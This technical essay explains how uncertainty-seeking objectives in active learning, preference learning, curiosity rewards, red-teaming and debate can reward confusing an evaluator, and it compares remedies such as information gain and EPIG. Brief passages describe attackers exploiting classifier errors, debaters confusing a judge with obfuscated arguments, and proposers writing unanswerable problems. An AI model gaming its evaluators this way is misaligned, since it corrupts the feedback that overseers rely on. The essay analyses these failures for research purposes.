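# Uncertainty-seeking objectives that reward confusing the evaluator instead of informing it

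## What uncertainty-seeking objectives reward, and who the evaluator is

An uncertainty-seeking objective scores cases higher when an evaluator is more uncertain about them, when its prediction error is larger, or when several evaluators disagree more. The score is used to choose cases or as a reward for producing them. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast its owner wants it to reach for plates on a kitchen table. The robot starts with every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely, and it picks the question that should eliminate the most wrong speeds, which is whether the owner prefers a reach at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. An owner whose ideal speed is below 5 should choose 4.9, and one whose ideal is above 5 should choose 5.1, so either answer removes half of the possibilities. But the two reaches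 look the same, so the owner can only guess, and the robot discards half of its hypotheses based on that guess.

A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second would divide the range at the same point, assuming owners prefer the speed nearer their ideal, and most owners could answer it immediately. A rule that scores questions only by how evenly they split the hypotheses gives both questions the same score.

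The owner is the evaluator in this example. An evaluator is anything whose answer or score an objective depends on: a person, a reward model, a classifier, a judge, or an agent's own prediction model. Designers of these objectives want informative cases, meaning cases whose correct answer would improve the learner on the inputs that matter. They can only measure uncertainty, so they hope that uncertain cases are informative. Often they are, but a system under pressure to find uncertain cases will also find the ones that aren't.

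### Where these objectives appear

In active learning, the learning algorithm chooses its own training examples and requests a label for each from an "oracle", usually a human annotator. The aim is to reduce the time spent on labeling, which can be considerable. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) reports that a trained linguist can take nearly seven hours to mark the individual speech sounds in one minute of recording. The simplest selection rule, uncertainty sampling, picks the example whose label the current model predicts with the least confidence. With two possible labels, this is the example whose predicted probability for either label is nearest one half.

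A reward model is a model that predicts which of two outputs people would prefer. Developers train it on human comparisons because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, people often find it easier to compare two outputs than to put a number on one, and do so more reliably. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out the usual form, the Bradley–Terry model. Each output i has a score rᵢ, and the probability that a person prefers i to j is

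P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rᵢ − rⱼ)).

The predicted probability that a person prefers one output to another depends only on the difference between their scores. A lead of one point gives a probability of about 0.73, and equal scores give 0.5. Developers then train a language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, so the reward model stands in for the people who made the comparisons. When developers use uncertainty to decide which pairs to show people next, they choose pairs with nearly equal scores first. Equal scores may mean that the reward model has yet to learn a difference that people see clearly, or that there is no difference to see.

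Curiosity rewards address a shortage of rewards rather than labels. An agent in a maze may receive a reward only at the exit, which it rarely reaches by wandering randomly. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which adds an intrinsic reward to the environment's extrinsic reward: total reward = extrinsic reward + β × intrinsic reward, where β sets the weight of the intrinsic reward. In a common version, the agent trains a model to predict its next observation, and the intrinsic reward is the size of the prediction error. The evaluator is this model, which is part of the agent. Large errors are meant to indicate unfamiliar surroundings, but a television showing static also produces them because its next frame is always unpredictable.

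Automated red-teaming uses one model to search for failures in another. In *Active Attacks* (2025), an attacker model writes prompts, a target model replies, and a classifier rates how harmful the exchange is, which determines the attacker's reward. Developers want these failures so they can evaluate the target and make it more robust (*GPT-Red*, 2026). The attacker seeks the target's errors more than its uncertainty in the narrow sense. Some designs also reward novelty, and *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) reviews that work. The method depends on the classifier's accuracy, because a harmless reply misjudged as harmful earns the attacker as much reward as a real failure.

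Debate is the loosest fit, because its reward has no term for uncertainty. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents answer the same question and take turns making short statements, after which a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent maximises its own probability of winning. The judge may know far less than the debaters, and the proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. A debater with the weaker case would nearly always lose a clear debate, but wins half the time if it confuses the judge into choosing at random. One way to do this is with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument known to contain an error that neither debater can locate.

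| Setting | What seeks uncertainty or error | Whose uncertainty or error counts | What the evaluator should supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active learning | The rule that picks the next example | The model in training | A correct label |
| Reward models learned from comparisons | The rule that picks which pairs people compare | The reward model | A person's real preference between two outputs |
| Curiosity rewards | The exploring agent | The agent's own prediction model | A signal that some part of the environment is still unlearned |
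| Automated red-teaming | The attacker model | The target model, as the harm classifier rates it | A correct verdict on whether the reply is harmful |
| Debate | A debater with the weaker case | The judge | A decision for the more truthful debater |

In the first two rows, the score measures a model's uncertainty, but someone else gives the answer. The score therefore doesn't show whether that person can answer, which is why the robot's question went wrong.

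### Entropy, and two kinds of uncertainty

The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy. If the possible outcomes have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because each outcome has probability ½ and contributes half a bit. A coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.88 bits, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. One bit is the maximum for a question with two possible answers, and the robot's forecast of its owner's reply to "4.9 or 5.1?" reaches it. With more than two labels, uncertainty sampling often chooses the example with the highest entropy.

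The same predicted probability can reflect two kinds of uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, contrast a coin toss with the question whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who knows no Swahili may give each answer a probability of one half, as for the coin, but a dictionary would settle the question about the word, while nothing can settle the toss in advance. Uncertainty that more data would remove is called reducible, or epistemic, and the rest is called irreducible, or aleatoric. Both kinds can occur in the same object, such as a coin whose bias is completely unknown. The best forecast for its next toss is one half, with an entropy of 1 bit, the same as for a coin known to be fair. Repeated tosses would reveal the unknown coin's bias but nothing new about the fair coin.

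The boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on the circumstances. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap when the learner has only one feature of each object but separate cleanly when it has a second. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) points out that better guidelines can reduce variation among human annotators, which people often treat as irreducible.

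Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives a precise example of this dependence. A learner could collect labels from two places. At the first, which supplies all its training data, the labels are fair coin flips. At the second, the label equals a hidden bit, about which the coin flips carry no information. The learner has to predict the label at the second place. Its uncertainty is 1 bit, which no amount of data from the first place reduces, but a single observation from the second removes it. By the ordinary standard, this uncertainty is ignorance rather than chance. Young concludes that whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on both the uncertainty and how the data are collected. Similarly, in the kitchen example, the owner's ideal speed can be learned from questions about speeds that look different, but not from any number of questions about speeds that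 look alike.

### Three ways to score highly without informing

A case with high uncertainty may be informative, but it may also be one that nobody can answer, one whose answer does not matter for the task, or one that the evaluator answers wrongly. These categories are a working division rather than a standard taxonomy, and they can overlap.

In practice, an evaluator can't answer the 4.9 against 5.1 question. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) gives a similar example, in which the evaluator must classify a handwritten blur midway between a 5 and a 7. An honest evaluator would reply "I don't know" to both, but many interfaces don't offer that option, so a forced choice enters the training data as though it were a judgement.

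An irrelevant case is different, because the evaluator may answer it easily and correctly. If the robot asks how fast it should reach for plates on a ship in a storm, the owner may have a firm opinion, but that opinion will never be useful in a kitchen. Settles describes the equivalent in classification, where an outlier can lie on the model's decision boundary, and so get the highest uncertainty score, but resemble so few other examples that its label barely improves the model. The problem remains even when the objective measures real learning. *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning* (Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues, 2023) observes that some models can gain unlimited information about their parameters that is irrelevant to the predictions the user wants.

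Wrong answers do more damage than missing ones. Angluin and colleagues compared evaluators that may decline to answer certain questions with evaluators that may answer them falsely. They showed that any class of concepts that can be learned efficiently despite false answers can also be learned despite omissions, and they left the converse as an open problem. They also exhibited a class of concepts for which the number of questions needed with false answers exceeds any polynomial in the number needed with omissions. In practice, asking the same question again will often expose a guess, because the replies vary, but a person with a consistent mistaken belief will give the same reply, which looks like confirmation.

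"Evaluator failure" covers both unanswerable and wrongly answered cases, because in both the evaluator does not provide what the objective depends on. Irrelevance is a fault of the objective alone.

The timing of the score also matters. Uncertainty sampling scores an example before anyone has answered, so it cannot reward a mistake directly, but it can favour examples where mistakes are common. It tends to do so because, as a model improves, its boundary between two classes approaches the one that people draw, and Angluin and colleagues note that people are typically inconsistent about exactly where such boundaries lie. In red-teaming and debate, the reward comes after the evaluator's verdict, so a mistake earns the full reward and training makes whatever produced it more likely.

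### Selecting cases and generating them

How often an objective selects such cases depends heavily on where the candidates come from. In pool-based active learning, the learner ranks a fixed collection of unlabelled examples and requests labels for those at the top. These examples are things like photographs somebody took or documents somebody wrote, so most of them make sense to a person. In query synthesis, the learner constructs the examples itself. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) describes this as the logical extreme of pool-based learning, where the pool contains every possible input.

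A learning algorithm works on numerical features, while a person reads text or looks at pictures. *Textual Membership Queries* (2018) observes that a large part of the feature space corresponds to nothing a person could label. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang ran into this problem in 1992, when they used synthesised queries to train a neural network on handwritten characters. Settles reports that many of the images the learner generated, like the blur between a 5 and a 7, were artificial hybrids with no recognisable symbol.

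Synthesizing queries still has advantages. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) discusses problems, such as finding the straight line that separates two classes in a plane, where the error falls only polynomially with the number of labels if the learner must choose queries from a pool, but exponentially if it can construct its own. Unanswerable queries are also much less of a problem when the oracle is not a person. Settles cites a "robot scientist" that mixed chemicals and tested whether mutant yeast would grow in them, which gives a result however odd the mixture.

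With a human or a learned evaluator, the objective's flaws matter more with each step from selecting inputs towards generating them. Suppose that one candidate in 100,000 is unanswerable and receives the highest possible score. A pool of a thousand has about a 1 per cent chance of containing one, and a pool of a million will contain about ten. Large pools need care partly for this reason. Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that a bigger pool typically holds more obscure inputs, which an objective with no notion of relevance may favour.

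Training a generator does more than enlarge the pool of cases, because it can make bad cases more common, whereas a selection rule can only pick those already there. A generator that happens to produce a bad case is rewarded and becomes more likely to produce similar ones, which are rewarded in turn. Even if bad cases are rare at first, one found early in training can lead to many more, until they make up a large share of the output. *Active Attacks* warns of this concentration in red-teaming, where maximising the classifier's score alone would lead the attacker to exploit a few high-reward patterns. *GPT-Red* accordingly requires attacks to be diverse and valid as well as successful. The same problem arises in automatic problem generation, where one model, the proposer, writes problems and another, the solver, trains by attempting them. The proposer is rewarded when the solver is unsure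 of the answer. A hard problem with a definite solution leaves the solver unsure, but so does a problem with a missing premise, which is usually much easier to write.

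## Uncertainty about an answer compared with information from the answer

To tell a hard question from an unanswerable one, a learner also has to estimate how uncertain the answer would be if it already knew what it is trying to find out. The household robot would estimate how well it could predict the owner's reply if it knew the owner's ideal speed. It could usually predict the choice between 2 and 8 metres per second, but it could predict the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 only slightly better than chance.

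### Information gain

Information gain is the expected fall in uncertainty about the quantity being learned once the learner sees an answer. Here the quantity is the person's reward, w, which determines how much the person likes each behaviour. If q is the person's answer, then

information gain = H(w) − H(w | q),

where H(w) is the entropy of the robot's beliefs about the reward before it asks, and H(w | q) is the average entropy that remains afterwards.

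A second form of the same quantity is easier to interpret. The total uncertainty about the reward and the answer together is the same whichever of them the robot learns first, so

H(w) + H(q | w) = H(q) + H(w | q).

Rearranging gives

information gain = H(q) − H(q | w).

The first term, H(q), is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, given what it currently believes. The second, H(q | w), is the average uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the reward. This uncertainty comes from the person, who may guess or make a mistake, so learning more about the reward can't reduce it. Information gain is therefore the part of the uncertainty about the answer that learning the reward would remove.

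Three questions with two options each show the difference. In question A, the options are so alike that every possible reward makes each answer 50 per cent likely. In question B, half of the possible rewards make the first answer certain, and the other half make the second certain. Question C divides the rewards as B does, but people pick the wrong option 10 per cent of the time.

| Question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty left if the reward were known | Information gain |
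|---|---|---|---|
| A: the person can only guess | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B: the reward fixes the answer | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| C: as B, with 10 per cent errors | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The 0.47 for question C is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9. The first form of the equation gives the same gain. Before asking C, the robot considers the two halves of the rewards equally likely. Afterwards it gives one half 90 per cent and the other 10 per cent, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about which half is right. An error rate of 10 per cent therefore removes almost half of the information, but a rule based only on the uncertainty of the answer gives all three questions the same score.

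In practice, the robot samples rewards from its current beliefs, predicts the answer under each, and averages the results. For neural networks, an ensemble of separately trained models often replaces these samples.

### Why volume removal favours identical options

Volume removal was a popular way for robots to choose preference questions when Bıyık and colleagues studied the problem. The robot gives each possible reward a weight, and the weights add up to one. After an answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that a person with that reward would have given that answer. The weights then add up to less than one, and the shortfall is the volume removed. The robot asks the question with the largest expected shortfall.

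With a sample of possible rewards, this means choosing the question Q that minimises

Σ_q ( Σ_w P(q | Q, w) )².

Dividing the inner sum by the number of sampled rewards gives the robot's overall predicted probability of answer q. The method therefore minimises the sum of the squared predictions, which is equivalent to maximising one minus that sum. With two options, the highest possible score is ½, reached when the robot considers both answers equally likely, as it does for questions A, B and C.

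Bıyık and colleagues proved that a question whose K options are all identical is a global optimum. Each answer has a probability of 1/K, so the question scores 1 − 1/K. This is the maximum, because the squares of K probabilities that add up to one must total at least 1/K. The flaw is that the method measures the removed volume before it rescales the weights to add up to one. With two identical options, either answer halves every weight, which removes half of the volume, but rescaling then restores the robot's original beliefs exactly. The question's information gain is therefore zero, the lowest possible score.

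The paper's printed proof averages over rewards after squaring the probabilities, whereas the formula above averages before squaring. The theorem holds either way, but the printed version would give question B a score of 0. Only the formula above matches the paper's example, in which A and B are equally good.

Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier studies. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the objective's many local optima, where a search algorithm can stop before it reaches identical options. Bıyık's 2022 dissertation, *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, repeats this explanation. If it is right, a better search algorithm would have made the robot's questions worse. The dissertation also reports that volume removal learned poorly on two simulated tasks when it searched over all possible movements. Bıyık suggests that a poor local optimum or the flaw in the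 objective could be the cause, but the experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

### Evidence from simulations and people

The 2019 experiments compared the two methods on four simulated tasks: an abstract linear system, a car sharing a road with another vehicle, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and an arm that reaches past obstacles. For each task, the researchers created 100 simulated users with random rewards. Both methods chose from 500,000 randomly generated questions. The researchers measured success by alignment, the cosine of the angle between the true reward weights and the robot's estimates. Alignment equals 1 when the two point in the same direction.

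The robot learned faster with information gain on all four tasks. Users also gave fewer wrong answers than with volume removal, especially to the early questions, but only slightly fewer than with random questions. Much of the improvement in ease therefore came from avoiding the unusually hard questions that volume removal selects. The simulated users answered according to the kind of model that the robot assumed, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when that model is wrong.

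The studies with people were smaller, with 15 participants for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each participant answered 30 questions per task, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the information-gain questions as easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs among them that they could not tell apart, and the difference was significant for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005) but not for the physical robot.

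A question can be easy to answer but useless, so at the end of the two simulated tasks, participants also compared a movement optimised for the reward learned through information gain with one optimised for the reward learned through volume removal. They significantly preferred the information gain movement (p < 0.05). The researchers left the physical robot out of this comparison because computing the movements would have taken too long. They had also asked participants to rank the features of each task beforehand to encourage consistent answers, and people may be less consistent without that preparation.

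The 2019 paper also offered a guarantee that a robot choosing one question at a time would gain nearly as much information as the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues withdrew this guarantee in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020). Such a guarantee requires that earlier answers never make a later question more valuable, but with information gain they can, because one answer may reveal which follow-up is worth asking. Volume removal does have a guarantee, but it applies to the volume before rescaling, so we can infer little from it about how much the robot learns. The 2020 paper also cites work by Habibian and colleagues, who found that easy questions can mislead people about what the robot has already learned.

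### The "About Equal" option and when to stop

People who can't choose between two options should be able to say so. Bıyık and colleagues tested a third answer, "About Equal", in their simulations, although the people in their studies had to choose one of the two options. The model has a threshold δ, the smallest difference in reward that a person can perceive. If the two options have rewards R₁ and R₂, the probabilities are

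P(prefer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₂ − R₁)),

P(prefer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + R₁ − R₂)),

P(about equal) = (e^(2δ) − 1) × P(prefer 1) × P(prefer 2).

When δ is 0, the probability of "About Equal" is zero and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry. With δ = 1, the value used in the experiments, a person facing two identical options answers "About Equal" about 46 per cent of the time and picks each option about 27 per cent of the time. If one option scores three points higher, the person prefers it 88 per cent of the time and answers "About Equal" 10 per cent of the time.

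The third answer improved volume removal, because identical options no longer make every answer equally likely and so no longer get the top score. They still score 0.64 out of a possible 0.67, though, and the fix depends on δ. At δ = ln 2 (about 0.69), a person facing identical options gives each of the three answers one third of the time, which makes identical options a global optimum again. Information gain avoids this problem at any threshold, because the answer probabilities for identical options are the same under every reward.

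The "About Equal" option also sped up learning with information gain and reduced the number of wrong answers. Part of the benefit came from the "About Equal" answers themselves, which indicate that two rewards are close. When the researchers discarded those answers, learning slowed on three of the four tasks and changed little on the fourth. Bıyık extends the idea to a slider, on which people show how strongly they prefer one option over the other. In simulated driving and in two studies with people, the slider improved learning compared with a simple choice.

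A robot also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues score each question by its information gain minus a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and stop when even the best score is negative. In simulations with 100 new users per task, this rule stopped at close to the best moment. Volume removal has no equally simple rule, because its score for identical options stays at ½ however much the robot has learned. A high score therefore doesn't show that useful questions remain.

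The proof that the stopping rule is optimal covers only sequences of questions fixed in advance. A robot that waits for each answer may do better by continuing past the point where the rule stops, because a question not quite worth asking for its own answer can still be worthwhile if it shows what to ask next.

### When people guess more than the model predicts

Information gain uses a model of how people answer to calculate H(q | w), and Bıyık and colleagues name the model's accuracy as a limitation of their method. The kitchen example shows how much information gain depends on this model. Suppose the owner's reward falls by β points for every metre per second between the robot's speed and the ideal, and the owner chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers often call β the rationality parameter, and a higher value makes the owner's choices more reliable. If every ideal speed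 from 0 to 10 is equally likely, the information gains are as follows.

| Assumed β | "4.9 or 5.1?" | "2 or 8?" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 bits | 0.76 bits |
| 100 | 0.998 bits | 0.998 bits |

At β = 1, the question about 2 and 8 is roughly a hundred times as informative as the one about 4.9 and 5.1. At β = 100, the robot assumes that the owner can reliably tell 4.9 from 5.1, and the two questions are equally informative. H(q | w) is then almost zero, so the robot again chooses questions only by its uncertainty about the answer.

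The robot then learns the wrong thing from the answer. Suppose the owner's ideal speed is 3, but the owner can't tell the options apart and guesses 5.1. With β = 100, the robot reduces the weight of 3 by a factor of about 500 million relative to the speeds above 5.1. Its next questions will distinguish among those higher speeds.

*Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, a 2023 review, explains that Bayesian methods account for uncertainty within a model but not for the possibility that the model itself is wrong. In occasional "catastrophic" cases, the learner keeps choosing similar questions and collects a poor dataset. A wrong model does more harm here than in ordinary statistics because it determines both which data the learner collects and how the learner interprets them.

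Smaller errors in the model also accumulate. Suppose the robot assumes a 10 per cent error rate, as in question C, but the person is guessing. After nine questions that divide the rewards in the same way, the answers split 5 to 4 about half of the time, and the robot is 90 per cent sure of the side with more answers. Otherwise they split at least 6 to 3, and the robot is more than 99.8 per cent sure. In both cases it is wrong half of the time.

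### Learning and checking the error model

The 5 to 4 split in this example suggests that the person errs more than 10 per cent of the time. Someone with a 10 per cent error rate would produce such a split in fewer than 1 per cent of such sequences, while someone who guesses would do so almost half of the time. A robot can detect this only if it estimates the error rate from the answers instead of fixing it in advance.

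Bıyık and colleagues tested this idea in a limited way by giving 100 simulated users different thresholds for "About Equal", between 0 and 2, and hiding them from the robot. The robot estimated each user's threshold along with the reward. It learned more slowly than when it knew the threshold, but faster than when users had to choose one of two options. This supports estimating an unknown number in the model of human answers, though the form of the model already matched how the simulated users answered.

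*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) reports evidence on the rationality parameter, β, from simulations and a study with people. Assuming that people are more rational than they are had "dire effects" on the accuracy of the learned reward. Fitting β to real answers for each type of feedback worked better than using a default value, even when people had systematic biases that the model could not represent. The fitted value also affected which type of feedback the robot should ask for. When people acted very poorly, comparisons were more informative than demonstrations, although the opposite is often true.

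Fitting β works best when the learner has some independent evidence about the right answers. Otherwise, a person who makes the same mistake every time looks very rational because their answers are consistent. Using a single β also means treating every comparison as equally reliable. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) instead varies β between comparisons according to how reliable the feedback is likely to be. The learner then gives less weight to answers that probably reflect a bias.

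Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, go further by modelling which features of a task a person attends to. In one example, someone shows a robot how to move a coffee mug but takes little care over the mug's distance from people. The robot first uses the demonstrations to identify which features the person taught badly. It then discards what it concluded about those features, keeps what it learned about the well-taught ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones, such as the distance to an apple, have little effect on the reward. Information gain then favours questions about the badly taught features.

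The robot also tells the person which features it is unsure about and asks them to concentrate on those. The error model gives each feature its own β, which is zero for every feature the explanation leaves out, so a question about two movements that differ only in those omitted features has an information gain of zero. The explanation is meant to make people behave as the model assumes, and it helps only if they follow it.

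In simulations with a robot arm, Merker and colleagues found that their corrected starting beliefs beat the standard method by up to 30.8 per cent when the robot could ask only a few questions. The simulated people attended to exactly the features the explanation named, so the user study is the better test of the explanations. There, the corrected beliefs and the explanations each significantly improved the learned reward, and using both improved it further.

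Even a carefully fitted error model may fail on the questions that a robot selects. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) considers language models that compare outputs in place of people. A judge's errors may cancel out over an ordinary set of comparisons, but active selection changes the mix, so they may no longer do so. Suppose a judge overrates long answers to one kind of question and underrates them for another. Its average error may be zero on a balanced set but large on a selection drawn mostly from one kind. Developers should measure error rates on the comparisons that their rule selects as well as on random ones.

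Other researchers accept that the model will be partly wrong and try to limit the damage. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) treats choosing a question as a game against an opponent called nature. The experimenter chooses a question, and nature then changes how the answers arise, within a fixed limit, to reduce the information gained. Because the limit applies to the average change, nature can concentrate its changes on the questions that look most informative. The experimenter chooses the question that does best in this worst case. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) instead replaces the usual way of updating beliefs with one that depends less on the assumed model. Its version of information gain performed about as well as the standard one when the model was right, and tended to do better when it was wrong.

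A learner can also choose questions that test its model. *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification* (2023) proposes two measures to use alongside ordinary information gain. One favours experiments whose results hold up even if the model is somewhat wrong, and the other favours experiments that would reveal the error. The household robot could test its model by showing the owner 4.9 against 5.1 several times, with the order of the options switched. The answers would teach the robot little about the owner's ideal speed, but they would show whether the owner can tell the two speeds apart.

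### When hard choices teach more

A question can be hard because its options barely differ, or because they differ greatly but have advantages that roughly balance. Maximizing information gain often selects the balanced kind late in learning. Suppose β is 1 and the robot has narrowed the owner's ideal speed to between 4.5 and 5.5. The owner has trouble choosing between 2 and 8, because both are about equally far from ideal. That question still yields about 0.056 bits, nine times as much as the question about 4.9 and 5.1, because the owner's preference between 2 and 8 depends more strongly on the exact ideal speed. Maximizing information gain therefore avoids questions that people can only guess at, but doesn't always produce questions that they find easy.

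*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) argues more generally that hard decisions can be more informative than easy ones. It studies what an observer can learn about people's values by watching them decide under uncertainty. If a traveller has a perfectly accurate negative test for a dangerous disease, nobody would quarantine them, so the decision reveals nothing about how anyone weighs freedom against public health. If the traveller has symptoms but no test result, people with different values may decide differently.

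In the basic model, a person makes a yes-or-no decision and knows the probability that "yes" is correct. The loss is c for a mistaken "yes" and 1 − c for a mistaken "no", where c lies between 0 and 1. The best policy is to say "yes" whenever the probability is at least c. If c is 0.2, for instance, the person quarantines anyone with at least a 20 per cent chance of being infected. The observer sees the decisions and estimates c from the probability at which they switch from "no" to "yes".

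Only cases near this point locate it precisely. Laidlaw and Russell prove that the observer can estimate c to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. Here δ is the allowed chance of failure, unrelated to the threshold for "About Equal", and p_c measures how common cases near c are. If the probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, then p_c is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to estimate c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, the bound rises to 738. If every case is obvious, no method can reliably find c, however many decisions it observes.

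These results concern uncertainty about facts. The person deciding on a quarantine doesn't know whether the traveller is infected, but the options are clearly different and mistakes matter. The basic theorem also assumes that the person always follows the best policy, even when the probability is close to c. If people guessed in those cases, their decisions would not switch at a definite point, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

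Laidlaw and Russell relax this assumption for people who make systematic mistakes by ignoring some of the evidence. An emergency doctor, for example, might decide whether to treat a heart attack using only blood pressure and heart rate. If the observer knows which evidence the doctor uses, the same formula applies, with p_c measured using that evidence alone. If the observer doesn't know, it can still recover c under additional conditions, but the number of decisions it needs may grow with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, so halving the error ε could take about four times as many decisions instead of twice as many.

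## What disagreement among models measures

Developers who use an ensemble of neural networks to estimate information gain measure the spread of the members' predictions, called ensemble disagreement. Models trained on the same data should differ only where the data leave the answer open. If so, disagreement indicates reducible uncertainty.

### Query by committee

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) worked out this idea on two simple problems in *Query by Committee*. One is a high-low game, in which a teacher has a hidden threshold between 0 and 1. The learner names a number, and the teacher says whether it is above or below the threshold. The committee is an even number of models, each picked at random from those that fit every reply so far. The learner asks about a number that half of the committee places above the threshold and half below.

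The thresholds that fit the replies form an interval, and a large committee splits evenly on a question near its middle. The reply then removes half of the interval, which gives the learner 1 bit of information. Ten such questions leave less than a thousandth of the original range. Ten random questions leave a sixth of it on average, because more and more of them fall outside the interval, where the learner already knows the answer. The second problem, in which one simple linear classifier learns to imitate another, shows the same contrast. The error falls exponentially with the number of committee questions, but only as an inverse power of the number of random ones. However, the learner has to search random inputs for one that splits the committee, and this takes longer as the models improve.

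In both problems, the teacher never makes a mistake and the models can represent the true rule exactly. The members can therefore disagree only because the replies so far don't settle the question.

### From votes to probabilities

A vote ignores how confident each model is. If five models give "yes" probabilities of 0.49, 0.49, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.51, the vote splits three to two, as evenly as five votes can, even though every model is predicting close to a coin toss. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues, 2011) instead uses the information-gain formula, with the model's parameters as the quantity to learn. Its rule, Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), takes the entropy of the models' average prediction and subtracts the average entropy of their separate predictions. The score is high when each model is confident but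 their predictions disagree.

| Probability of "yes" from five models | Entropy of the average prediction | Average entropy of each prediction | Estimated information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 from all five | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.58 bits | 0.42 bits |
| 0.95 from all five, but the answer is "no" | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 bits |

Uncertainty sampling ranks the first two cases equally, but BALD ignores the first because the models agree that the answer is a toss-up. In the second case, either answer would be evidence against two of the models. The third case is dangerous because its score is zero even though the label would correct all five models. The score would also be zero if "yes" were right.

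Houlsby and colleagues tested BALD with Gaussian processes, which represent their own uncertainty explicitly. One artificial dataset had a block of randomly labelled points on the boundary between the classes. BALD did well there, but selection by entropy or committee votes did poorly because neither separates noise from ignorance. On many of the real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, which Houlsby and colleagues took as a sign that those datasets contained little noise.

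A high disagreement score marks an informative case only if the case bears on inputs that matter, the label is right, and the models differ only because they lack data. To rely on a low score, a developer also needs models to differ whenever they lack data.

### Information about inputs that matter

Even with perfect labels, a learner can gather information that barely improves its predictions. Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997) showed this in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm* by adding a second threshold to the high-low game. Inputs come in two equally common types, each with its own hidden threshold, and a question at the midpoint of the interval where either threshold could still lie yields 1 bit. A learner that spends ten questions on one type gains 10 bits, as does a learner that spends five on each. If both then predict with thresholds picked at random from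 those still possible, the learner that asked about only one type is wrong about 17 per cent of the time, and the learner that asked about both is wrong about 1 per cent of the time.

The remedy in that paper is to take questions from the natural stream of inputs. For each input, the learner picks two members at random and asks for the label only if they disagree. The type with the wider interval causes more disagreements, so it receives more questions. Freund and colleagues proved that the error of this two-member committee falls exponentially as long as the average information from its questions stays above a fixed minimum. The proof still assumes noise-free labels.

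Bickford Smith and colleagues changed the score itself. Their expected predictive information gain (EPIG) measures what a candidate's label would reveal about the labels of the inputs on which the model will be used:

EPIG(x) = average over x\* of [ H(y\*) − H(y\* | y) ].

Here x is the candidate and y is its label. The target input x\* is drawn at random from the inputs the user cares about, and y\* is its label. The expression in brackets is the usual information gain, where the quantity being learned is the target's label.

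Suppose five models give a candidate the probabilities 0.1, 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9, as in the table. If they give a target the same probabilities in the same order, the candidate's label shows which models to trust on the target and provides 0.20 bits about the target's label. If they give the target 0.1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9, the models that better predicted the candidate's label are still evenly split about the target, so the candidate's label provides no information about the target's. The candidate's BALD score is 0.42 bits in both cases.

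In a synthetic problem with two classes and a pool of 100,000 unlabelled points, BALD tended to choose points at the extremes of the input space and did much worse than random selection, while EPIG performed well. BALD's accuracy fell as the pool grew, even though every point came from the same distribution. On three real datasets (telescope readings, satellite images and speech recordings), EPIG beat BALD in some comparisons and matched it in others.

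Bickford Smith and colleagues also ran three tests on images of handwritten digits. In one, the task was to tell 1s from 7s, but the pool contained all ten digits and the labeller answered "neither" for the other eight. EPIG beat BALD and random selection in all three tests, and its lead over BALD was largest in the test with 1s and 7s. It kept most of its advantage when the researchers drew the target inputs from the pool, as a user with no better knowledge of the targets would have to. EPIG needs extra computation because it compares each candidate with many targets.

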